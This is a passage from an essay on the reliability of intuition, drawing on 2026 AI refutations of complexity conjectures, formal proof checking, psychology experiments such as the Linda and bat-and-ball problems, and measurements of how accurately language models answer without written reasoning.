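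The most important example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every requirement in a list, where each requirement involves three variables, such as "P or Q or not-R". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, which is over a billion for 30 variables. The hypothesis is that, for some number c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.01, this minimum would double with every hundred variables added.

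*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's algorithm, which takes about 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks very slowly towards zero. For any constant c > 0, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation. The result doesn't give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and Fortnow points out that claims researchers had derived from the hypothesis may still be true.

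Researchers had believed the hypothesis mainly because nobody could find a much better algorithm. Beame (2024) notes in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* that after more than 50 years of effort, the best algorithms for such problems barely improved on trying every possibility. He calls it reasonable to conjecture that this reflects how hard the problems are.

Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains a draft that Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, wrote about two years earlier. He described the Exponential Time Hypothesis as widely believed. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, which he said was not mathematical evidence, and that in his opinion it was true. He had a further reason to believe the weaker claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time (at most about n², n³ or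 some other fixed power of n steps), because such an algorithm would also make thousands of other problems easy. He wished there were a similar argument for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but doubted that anyone could find one.

Gasarch gave similar reasons for claiming that deciding whether any three numbers on a list of n add up to zero needs about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network needs about n³. Anthropic found algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. These exponents are only slightly lower, but the claims were that they couldn't be lowered at all.

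Experts relied partly on a sense of elegance when judging how fast multiplication could be. The method taught in school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest method, until a 23-year-old found a faster one in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*). In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced the number of steps to about n × log n × log log n, and conjectured that n log n was possible. Communications of the ACM reports that computer scientists found the longer formula "disturbingly inelegant".

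Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, proved the conjecture. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, says that n log n "was widely believed to be optimal". OpenAI's new algorithm takes fewer steps, about n × (log n)^(1 − κ), where κ is a tiny positive number. This formula is uglier than n log n. Harvey jokes that most of OpenAI's many other ludicrous results "were at least supposed to be true". Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that contributors later checked the algorithm by computer and improved κ to 2^(−14.38), which is about 1 in 21,000.

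The same post has other examples of experts using elegance as a clue. In 1976 two researchers independently found a method that, for a common version of the travelling salesman problem, always produces a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Some people thought 1.5 was the best possible because it is a neat number. In 2020 three researchers proved them wrong by improving it by 1 divided by 10³⁶. Elegance was therefore a correct clue that n log n was possible, but it misled people into thinking that n log n and 1.5 were the best possible.

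The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is not an example of experts being confidently wrong. It concerns how many edges it takes to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. In a cube, which has six faces and three dimensions, three edges are always enough. The original Hirsch conjecture was that the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough, and Francisco Santos refuted it in 2010. The polynomial version allows more edges, as long as the limit is some polynomial in the number of faces and the number of dimensions.

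OpenAI disproved this version too. But Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, says that some researchers had expected it to be true, some had expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to "prove or disprove" it. Huiberts reports that the smallest counterexample has 10^(10^19) dimensions, so nobody could have noticed one by examining familiar shapes.

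Experts reached these beliefs by induction, mostly because people had looked for something and not found it, rather than simply by understanding a claim. Someone can understand 3-SAT and have no idea how fast the best algorithm is. A failed search is good evidence only if people would probably have found the thing had it existed. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook 2026) described another a month later. This suggests that the fast algorithm was not too complicated to find, and that decades of failure were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

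The refutations therefore provide little evidence for or against the understanding-based view, which is about intuitions that come from concepts. They are more relevant to how far we should trust experts' agreement on claims that nobody has checked.

### Mistakes in published proofs

A mathematician who reads a proof accepts each step because it seems right to her, so mistakes in published proofs are usually steps that seemed right to the author and the referees. Computers can now find many of these mistakes by checking a formal version of the proof. The Jordan curve theorem has formal proofs, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists other theorems that do, including the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

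The largest test so far concerns the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the ones from which all finite groups are built. The classification lists every finite simple group, and all but 26, called the sporadic groups, belong to infinite families. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling about 15,000 pages.

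Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite this proof in the proof assistant Lean. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Most of the problems it exposed were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more significant.

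The most serious problem involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report finding an issue in a published argument for it and using a different route. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

So the experts were right about the theorem, although some of their reasons were bad. One explanation is that mathematicians seldom rely on a single argument. They also notice whether a result fits with other results and with the examples they know. If a proof has a gap but its conclusion is true, someone can often find another way to prove it.

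We can't turn the 34 departures into an error rate for published articles, because several may come from the same article and Axiom decided which ones were significant. Most articles also receive much less attention than those about the classification. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas of interest. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all of them. One was in a proof he already had doubts about, from a paper he had co-written. He didn't choose the papers at random, and the AI may have missed other mistakes.

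Computer checking also doesn't remove the need for human judgement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The computer would reject any proof of it, but only a person can see that it isn't the statement they meant. Even someone who knows what the theorem says can easily make this sort of mistake.

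A checked formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof it was based on is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI can translate a written proof into a formal one that passes the check but doesn't match the original argument. The formal proof of the classification shows that the theorem is true, but someone still has to compare the original arguments with the formal ones to find out how often the original authors made mistakes.

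### Why famous failures don't give an error rate

People remember Takagi's curve and Russell's paradox because they are surprising. They rarely discuss the obvious claims that turned out to be true, such as that two circles have at most two points in common. A list of famous mistakes can't give us an error rate, because it leaves out the total number of judgements.

It isn't clear how to count mathematical intuitions. If "1 + 1 = 2", "1 + 2 = 3" and all the other simple sums count as separate intuitions, we can make the error rate as low as we like by adding more sums. The rate will be much higher if they all count as a single intuition about small numbers. This is the generality problem again, since the rate depends on which judgements we group together.

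The 2026 results don't solve this problem. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) says that OpenAI's October 2026 release included 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems, but that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Experts may have been right more often, or less often, about the problems that remain open.

Some beliefs are also much easier to refute than to confirm. A single algorithm was enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Proving it would have required showing that no possible algorithm was fast enough, which would also have settled whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, one of the most famous open questions in computer science. The beliefs of this kind that people manage to settle will therefore tend to be false, even if most such beliefs are true.

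Gasarch wrote down his opinions before he knew the answers, so his draft avoids one common problem. But he published it only after its three claims had failed, and he might not have published it if they had all held up. He adds that he was glad the unique games conjecture, another of his favourite assumptions about hard problems, turned out to be true, because that made his score one out of four instead of zero.

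Calculating a meaningful error rate would require choosing claims without regard to whether intuition gets them right, recording people's judgements about them in advance, and finding the answers in a way that doesn't depend on those judgements.

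## How reliable are people's quick judgements about concepts they grasp?

Unlike historians of mathematics, psychologists can measure error rates, because they write the questions, work out the answers by arithmetic or logic, and record how many people get them right. But they usually pick questions they expect people to get wrong, so their percentages don't measure how reliable quick judgements are in general. They do show how often people can get a question wrong when they know what every word in it means.

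### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 undergraduates about an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second.

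That answer can't be right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. For example, if there is a 5% chance that she is a bank teller, and a 90% chance that she is a feminist if she is one, the chance that she is both is 4.5%. In general, P(A and B) is never greater than P(B), which is called the conjunction rule.

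Tversky and Kahneman think people judge probability by how well each description fits Linda. When they asked other students how closely she resembled a typical member of each group, 85% ranked feminist bank tellers above bank tellers and below feminists. That ranking is reasonable, since an added detail can make a description fit her better even though it can't make the description more probable.

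The students may have answered this way because they took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the question to rule this out.

| Who answered | What they had to do | Made the error |
|---|---|---|
| 142 undergraduates | choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| 119 undergraduates | rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 82% |
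| 75 undergraduates | rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the first | 57% |
| 60 undergraduates | choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 56% |
| 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 36% |

The misreading may explain some of the errors, but more than half of the undergraduates still made the mistake when the wording ruled out that misreading. Training in statistics helped only when the two statements were easy to compare. When they appeared in a list of eight, 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science ranked them the wrong way round.

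Doctors did no better with questions about medicine. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 of them about patients such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. In problems like this, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked having both symptoms as more probable than having the unusual one. Of the 62 who were asked how they had understood the question, 60 said they had not assumed that a patient with one symptom had no others.

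The students may also have taken "probable" to mean something like "plausible", as it can in everyday speech, and given a sensible answer to a different question. The error is much less common when researchers ask for numbers, such as how many out of 100 people fit each description. This might be because numbers remove the ambiguity, or because they make it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

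### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which only 32% of people got the problem right. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) gave it to 3,428 people, most of them American students, along with two other problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The answer is 47 days, but many people say 24. Only 17% solved all three, and 33% solved none.

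These rates vary a lot between groups, so the 32% figure does not describe human intuition in general. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 48% of Frederick's respondents solved all three. *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* reports that Chinese students solved bat-and-ball problems 68% of the time online and 87% of the time with pen and paper.

Frederick also asked people what percentage of others would solve the problem. Those who answered 10 cents estimated 92%, and those who answered 5 cents estimated 62%. This is awkward for Boghossian, who thinks that impressions of obvious truth give strong justification, and that finding a claim obvious involves thinking any competent person would accept it. By that measure, people who got the problem wrong found their answer more obvious than people who got it right.

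Frederick later ran 59 more studies with Andrew Meyer, involving more than 72,000 people. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) describes two of their hints, for a version with prices a hundred times higher. When the researchers told people to consider whether the answer could be $5, most still answered $10. When the researchers told them that the answer was $5 and asked them to enter it, 23% still got it wrong. Some of them may not have been reading carefully, but this is unlikely to explain every case.

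It is less clear that "10 cents" is an intuition in the philosophers' sense. According to Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, Meyer and Frederick found that most people seem to get it by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and are often aware of doing so. If so, the answer comes from a quick, mistaken calculation. The verdict about Linda is a better example of something that just seems true.

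### How many people are right the first time?

Many psychologists have assumed that people who solve such problems think of the wrong answer first and then correct it. The psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues test this by asking people for an immediate answer, then showing them the problem again with no time limit.

*Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four experiments of this kind, with roughly 100 people in each. In one type of problem, a stereotype suggested one answer and the makeup of a group suggested another. For example, a group contains 995 I.T. technicians and 5 boxers, and someone picked from it at random is strong. Is this person more likely to be a boxer or a technician? Even if every boxer is strong and only a fifth of technicians are, the group has 5 strong boxers and 199 strong technicians, so the person is more likely to be a technician.

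In the other type of problem, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. An example is "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers because they need water too.

In two of the experiments, people had only three seconds to give their first answer, about as long as other participants took just to read the problem and click. In two, they also had to keep a pattern of dots in mind, which makes it hard to reason deliberately. The table gives average results for problems with a tempting wrong answer.

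| First answer | Final answer | Stereotype problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 30% | 42% |
| wrong | right | 10% | 6% |
| right | wrong | 3% | 4% |
| wrong | wrong | 57% | 48% |

People's first answers were right 33% of the time on the stereotype problems and 46% of the time on the logic problems. Both rates are below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. But when people's final answer was right, their first answer had also been right in 75% of cases for the stereotype problems and 88% for the logic problems. Time pressure and the dots did not make correct first answers less common. People were also highly confident in these answers, which suggests that they weren't just guessing.

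The bat-and-ball problem is harder. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) gave people eight seconds to answer problems like it while remembering a pattern. In two studies with 174 people in total, groups averaged 5% to 12% on their first answers, and still only 6% to 17% with unlimited time.

Researchers disagree about what a correct first answer shows. De Neys thinks that people often grasp simple logical relations automatically. A critic can say that people instead rely on a cue that happens to give the right answer, such as whether the conclusion is worded like the premises. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) examines which explanation is correct, and another 2025 paper, *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, is subtitled "All heuristics, no logic". Meyer and Frederick also doubt that most correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem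 are intuitive. This matters for the understanding-based view because a correct answer that comes from such a cue doesn't come from understanding.

### Interference or faulty understanding?

Supporters of the understanding-based view can attribute these mistakes to interference. On this explanation, the students fully understood "and" and "probable", but Linda's resemblance to a feminist made the wrong answer attractive. If so, their verdict was not based on understanding alone, and it is no evidence that intuitions based on understanding are unreliable. Alternatively, the students may have had a faulty grasp of probability, as Burge's patient did of arthritis.

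Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation has elements of both. They say most of the students accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract, but the impression of resemblance "blocked" them from applying it. One student, after admitting the rule was valid, said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." But Tversky and Kahneman also think that fully understanding a principle includes knowing when it overrides other considerations. They compare the students to a young child who expects the amount of water to stay the same when someone pours it into a taller glass, but still says the taller glass contains more water.

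By this standard, the students didn't fully understand the rule. Chudnoff's lower standard requires only a full grasp of the concepts in a proposition and how they combine. So the two sides may agree about what happened in the students' minds and disagree only about whether to call it full understanding.

Some evidence could help separate the two explanations. If interference causes the errors, people should do well on problems that use the same concepts without a tempting wrong answer. Frederick found that people do much better when a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same, but no wrong answer comes to mind as easily as 10 cents does, and the correct answer is 12 cents. Boissin and colleagues also used easy versions, which people got right at once about 94% of the time. These are weaker evidence because they left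 out the words "more than", which may be the words people misread.

People who understand a question should also recognise their mistake when someone points it out. Tversky and Kahneman discussed the medical problems with 24 doctors, most of whom seemed surprised and dismayed to have made such an elementary error. However, when 58 students read a correct argument about Linda and another that appealed to resemblance, 65% found the second more convincing. Haste can't easily explain this, since the students had read the correct argument.

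A third kind of evidence comes from training. Boissin and colleagues explained the bat-and-ball problem to some participants in a few sentences, two or three times. The trained participants' average score for first answers rose by 30 percentage points in one study and 46 in the other, compared with 12 and 6 for people who got no explanation. When 34 of the trained participants came back two months later, they still got 40% of their first answers right.

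Adults usually already know what "more than" means, so the training probably didn't teach them a new concept. It might have taught them a trick, such as halving the first number that comes to mind. To test this, the researchers added a problem that asks for the price of one ball when a bat and two balls cost $2.60 and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. Halving 60 cents gives 30 cents, but the right answer is 15. Trained participants improved on this problem too. But they improved no more than the other participants on different problems with tempting wrong answers, so they hadn't learned a general ability to resist such answers, only how to solve one kind of problem.

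A better test would ask each person to put the problem in their own words, solve a version with no tempting answer, and say what the bat would cost if the ball cost 10 cents. Someone who does all this correctly but still answers 10 cents to the original problem probably does so because of interference. A person who can't solve even the version with no tempting answer probably hasn't understood the problem.

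If interference explains most of the errors, the understanding-based view could still be right, but it would be less useful in practice. It might be that intuitions that come from understanding are very reliable but people have no good way to tell which of their intuitions those are.

### Do philosophical intuitions vary?

Nobody can check verdicts about philosophical cases against a list of correct answers, so experimental philosophers often test whether those verdicts change with things that shouldn't matter, such as where someone grew up or which story they read first.

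In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave American university students a story like Gettier's. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The researchers asked the students whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

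Among 66 students of Western background, 74% said he only believes it. But 57% of the 23 students of East Asian background, and 61% of the 23 whose families came from the Indian subcontinent, said he really knows. If they all understood the question the same way, then most students in at least one group were wrong, whichever answer is correct.

These were small groups, and later replications did not find the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several other claims about cultural and gender differences have also failed to hold up. In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Edouard Machery and colleagues tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and found that people in all four countries deny, in some cases, that a justified true belief is knowledge. They later extended this work to 24 sites and 17 languages and again found the verdict widespread.

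The wording of the question can still affect people's answers. Machery and colleagues found that more people denied knowledge when the options included saying that the character only feels as if he knows. This might be because the option makes the question clearer, or because it suggests the answer.

The order in which people read the stories can also affect their judgements. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg asked people about a man whose brain injury gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, although he has no idea why. People were more willing to say that he knows the temperature after reading about someone who clearly didn't know something, and less willing after reading about someone who clearly did.

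In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas, including versions of the runaway trolley, affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these questions or had already had a stable opinion about them. Making people pause to consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects either.

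The second study also tested the effect of wording, using a version of a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. Saving 200 of them is the same outcome as letting 400 die, but people tend to prefer a guaranteed outcome when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and a gamble when they are described in terms of deaths. The philosophers were as susceptible to this effect as other academics.

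The philosopher Joshua Knobe reviewed a large number of experiments in 2021. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that intuitions are surprisingly stable across sexes, cultures and levels of education, and that they also stay stable when researchers change the order of the questions or the surroundings. His conclusion is compatible with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results if most philosophical intuitions are stable and certain pairs of moral dilemmas are exceptions. It also undermines the early argument that intuitions vary too much to be trusted.

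Some of the variation may not be disagreement. People may fill in a story with different details, as in the case of the cardboard goldfinch, or use the same word for different concepts. Weinberg and colleagues tried to deal with the second possibility by asking students about someone who merely feels sure how a coin will land, and excluding those who said that this person knows. Some people taking a survey may also be guessing, or reasoning their way to an answer, and have no intuition about the case.

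### Agreement is not the same as truth

If two people understand a question in the same way and give opposite answers, one of them must be wrong, but if they give the same answer, both may still be wrong. Most people who answer the bat-and-ball problem, for example, give the same wrong answer, 10 cents. This mistake is very stable, but finding more people who make it would not make the answer correct. In *Epistemic Thought Experiments and Intuitions*, Hamdo goes further and says that using agreement as a test of truth is self-defeating.

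Agreement can still be evidence when people reach an answer independently, as when two thermometers from different factories give the same reading. But Machery and colleagues suggest that the verdicts about knowledge that people in Brazil and Japan reach may come from an innate way of thinking about knowledge that all humans share. If so, the verdicts are not independent, and we need some reason to think that this way of thinking is accurate.

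One reason to give agreement more weight about knowledge than about the ball is that the meaning of "know" depends at least partly on how people use the word, whereas the price of the ball doesn't depend on what anybody says. If nearly everyone who understands the word refuses to apply it to Bob, that is some evidence that Bob lacks what we call knowledge. But Ludwig's similar argument about competence allows for error in strange cases, and the ball problem shows that speakers can misapply ordinary words in the same way as one another.

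### When can people trust their intuitions?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying bad intuitions, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied good ones, such as those of experienced firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each of them was right. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues that people can learn, and plenty of practice with good feedback about mistakes. They also warned that a person's confidence is not a good guide to whether these conditions hold.

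A nurse on a newborn ward can meet both conditions, because sick babies show signs of illness and the nurse soon learns which babies were sick. Someone predicting politics decades ahead meets neither, because political events are too irregular and the person learns the outcome too late.

Simple arithmetic meets both conditions very well because its rules never change and children get thousands of sums marked. Most people get hardly any feedback on problems like the one about Linda, so someone who thinks a detailed story is more probable than a simpler one rarely finds out that this is a mistake.

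Harder mathematics is perfectly regular, but feedback on intuitions about it is often poor. Someone who draws curves all their life never draws one that is jagged at every point, so nothing corrects their belief that curves have tangents. Experts who believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis had decades of practice, but failing to find a fast algorithm felt the same to them as it would have if none existed. Mathematicians get better feedback when they can quickly prove or compute the answers to many similar questions.

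Everyday judgements about who knows what also seem to meet the conditions. If a woman says she knows where the water is, the people who follow her soon find out whether she is right. They can learn that people who have seen something for themselves are usually more reliable than people repeating a rumour.

Gettier cases are different, because the belief is true. The man who gets the job does have ten coins in his pocket, so anyone who relies on Smith's belief gets the same result as if Smith had known. A defender of the verdict can reply that people also get feedback about kinds of reasoning. Beliefs deduced from a falsehood are often false, so people may learn from experience not to trust them. That could explain why Smith's belief seems defective, but it doesn't show that a lucky true belief isn't knowledge.

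People mostly depend on feedback from others for that, as they do for many moral judgements. Such feedback can teach someone to agree with their community even when the community is wrong. For example, a child in a caste society will soon be corrected for letting someone from an excluded caste use the well.

Kahneman and Klein mention a doctor in the early twentieth century who was admired for predicting which of his patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Because his predictions kept coming true, he had every reason to trust his intuition. A philosophy teacher who corrects students until they share the standard verdict on Smith, and then counts their agreement as evidence for it, would make a similar mistake.

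## How accurate are AI models when they answer at once?

Psychologists try to keep people from reasoning before they answer by setting deadlines or having them memorize patterns of dots, but they can't be sure that this works. With an AI language model, a researcher can rule out written reasoning by writing the start of the model's answer and stopping the output after a few more words. The researcher can then ask the same model the same question without a length limit and measure how much written reasoning adds to accuracy.

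### What a model computes before its first word

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed series of layers. Each layer updates every token's numbers using those of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. It adds this token to the text, then goes through all the layers again to choose the next.

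A model that has to start with its answer makes only one pass through its layers before it begins answering. It can do many calculations in that pass, but mostly in parallel. A calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, and the number of layers doesn't increase with the length of the question. Written reasoning gets around this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and read it on the next pass.

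He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that if researchers erase a model's written reasoning, the model can't do better than the best possible procedure with a fixed number of successive steps. One test is equivalent to a puzzle about five cups in a row. The model reads a list of instructions, each of which rearranges the cups, and has to give their final order out of 60 possible orders. Small models that had learned to write down the order after each instruction solved lists of every length in the test. When the researchers erased what the models had written, their accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to answer at once could solve only short lists, though those with more layers could solve longer ones.

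He and colleagues also tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics, where erasing the reasoning reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the reasoning did. This suggests that the finished reasoning usually contains the answer, and the model's last pass only has to find it. These models had learned to rely on written reasoning, so a model trained to answer at once might have lost less accuracy.

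Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, got 45% of 907 mostly easy competition problems right without writing any reasoning. With reasoning, it solved about 91%. Its score without reasoning rose to 51% when the prompt either repeated the problem several times or included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer. The extra text contains no reasoning, but it probably lets the model do more calculations in parallel.

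### Is an immediate answer an intuition?

Nobody knows whether language models have conscious states, so we don't know whether a proposition ever strikes one as true. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the word "reasoning" poorly describes what these models compute, and the same objection could be made to "intuition".

The definition of intuition also excludes memory and testimony. A model learns mostly from text people have written, and its immediate answer may repeat something from that text. The answer may also involve inference. Suppose someone asks which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age when he died. A model that immediately answers "osmium" has presumably first worked out that he died at 76.

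People's intuitions may also involve unconscious inference, as Chudnoff allows. But he can still ask whether Albert's inference uses anything beyond the concepts in the proposition. With a language model, it is very hard to separate what belongs to a concept from everything else the model has learned. We can therefore use its immediate answers to measure how accurate a fast process can be, but not to determine whether understanding alone can justify a belief.

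### Asking for an immediate answer isn't enough

Most researchers who compare answers with and without reasoning just ask the model for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that only four of 20 published comparisons did anything to prevent the model from working through the problem in writing.

Models often ignore a request to answer at once. Ariel and colleagues told 29 models that anyone can download to give only the final answer, without any working. On two sets of mathematics problems, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time, and about two thirds of these long answers contained reasoning. Even when told not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models wrote long answers to a third of the questions in one of these sets.

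The researchers then forced immediate answers by writing the opening of each answer themselves and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens. This made a large difference for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that was the most accurate of the 36 they tested on mathematics. With its built-in reasoning mode off, asking it to reason step by step seemed to raise its accuracy on competition problems by only 2.7 percentage points over the immediate answers they had only requested, but raised it by 16.0 points over the forced answers.

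The choice of comparison also affects which models seem to benefit most from reasoning. For about a fifth of model pairs, which model gained more depends on which of the two measures is used. Studies that only ask for immediate answers therefore tend to make models look better at answering at once than they are.

A model may behave oddly when it is forced to answer at once by having someone else start its answer, as Ariel and colleagues found with one model. But forcing may soon be the only way to test the strongest models without reasoning, since the current flagships of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

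### Which tasks need written reasoning?

The gains vary a lot between tasks. The largest in the table below is from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that are easy for people. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models sort astronomical events into five classes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses the American law school admission test, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tests how well models predict individuals' answers to survey questions.

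| Task | Model | Gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that are easy for people | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28.8 points |
| Competition mathematics, compared with forced answers | Qwen4-Max | 16.0 points |
| Classifying astronomical events | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 | 7 to 12 points |
| Law school admission test, 1,037 questions | GPT-5 | 3.4 points |
| Law school admission test, 1,037 questions | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 points |
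| Predicting survey answers | Qwen 3, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 | no change above 2 points |

Except for the Qwen4-Max result, these figures come from turning a reasoning mode on and off or adjusting its level. If the models sometimes wrote out their working in the answer itself, the true gains from reasoning are larger.

On the law school test, Claude Opus 4 gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning questions and almost nothing on reading comprehension. Gains on this test can only be small, because both models got well over 90% right without reasoning. GPT-5 gained 3.4 points, which cut its errors by about half.

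Reasoning makes little difference to some judgements and makes others worse. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compares models' judgements of the feelings a text expresses. Reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when the models had to tell many emotions apart, but it made results worse in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the letters of a word, such as checking whether it reads the same backwards. Reasoning made one model worse at these tasks and made almost no difference to another on most of them.

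These results mostly fit the account of a single pass. A logic puzzle often requires a series of steps, each depending on the last, while a model may be able to pick up a reviewer's tone from many words at once. The astronomical task fits less clearly, because it seems to rely on recognition, yet reasoning helped.

### Problems the model has seen before

Psychologists' classic problems are a poor test of models. The bat-and-ball problem, for example, appears on many websites, so a model that immediately answers "5 cents" may only be reproducing a memorized answer.

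In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tried to avoid this by giving OpenAI's models newly written problems of the same kind. As the early models got larger, they gave the tempting wrong answer more often, much as people do. The ChatGPT models that followed mostly got the problems right, even when they couldn't write out any reasoning. But new numbers don't completely solve the problem, because a model may have learned from the famous version to subtract and then halve. Boissin and colleagues had the same worry about the people they trained.

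A better test changes the problem so that the famous answer is wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar. The ball then costs 10 cents, and a model that says 5 cents has answered the famous problem instead. People make the opposite mistake and treat the famous problem as if it were this easy one.

Current models still make mistakes like this. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of the wrong answers in their test, the model had solved a well-known puzzle without noticing a changed detail, or had accepted a false assumption in the question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the accuracy of reasoning models also depends on how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text.

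Memorization can distort scores in mathematics too. On well-known sets of competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 gets 80% to 90% right without reasoning and does about as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which suggests that the answers were in its training data. The 907 problems on which it scored 45% came from more obscure sources, and its accuracy fell as they got harder. Qwen4-Max's 16.0-point gain from reasoning was measured on one of the well-known sets. If it had memorized some of those answers, the gain would be larger on problems that weren't in its training data.

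### Stating a concept and applying it

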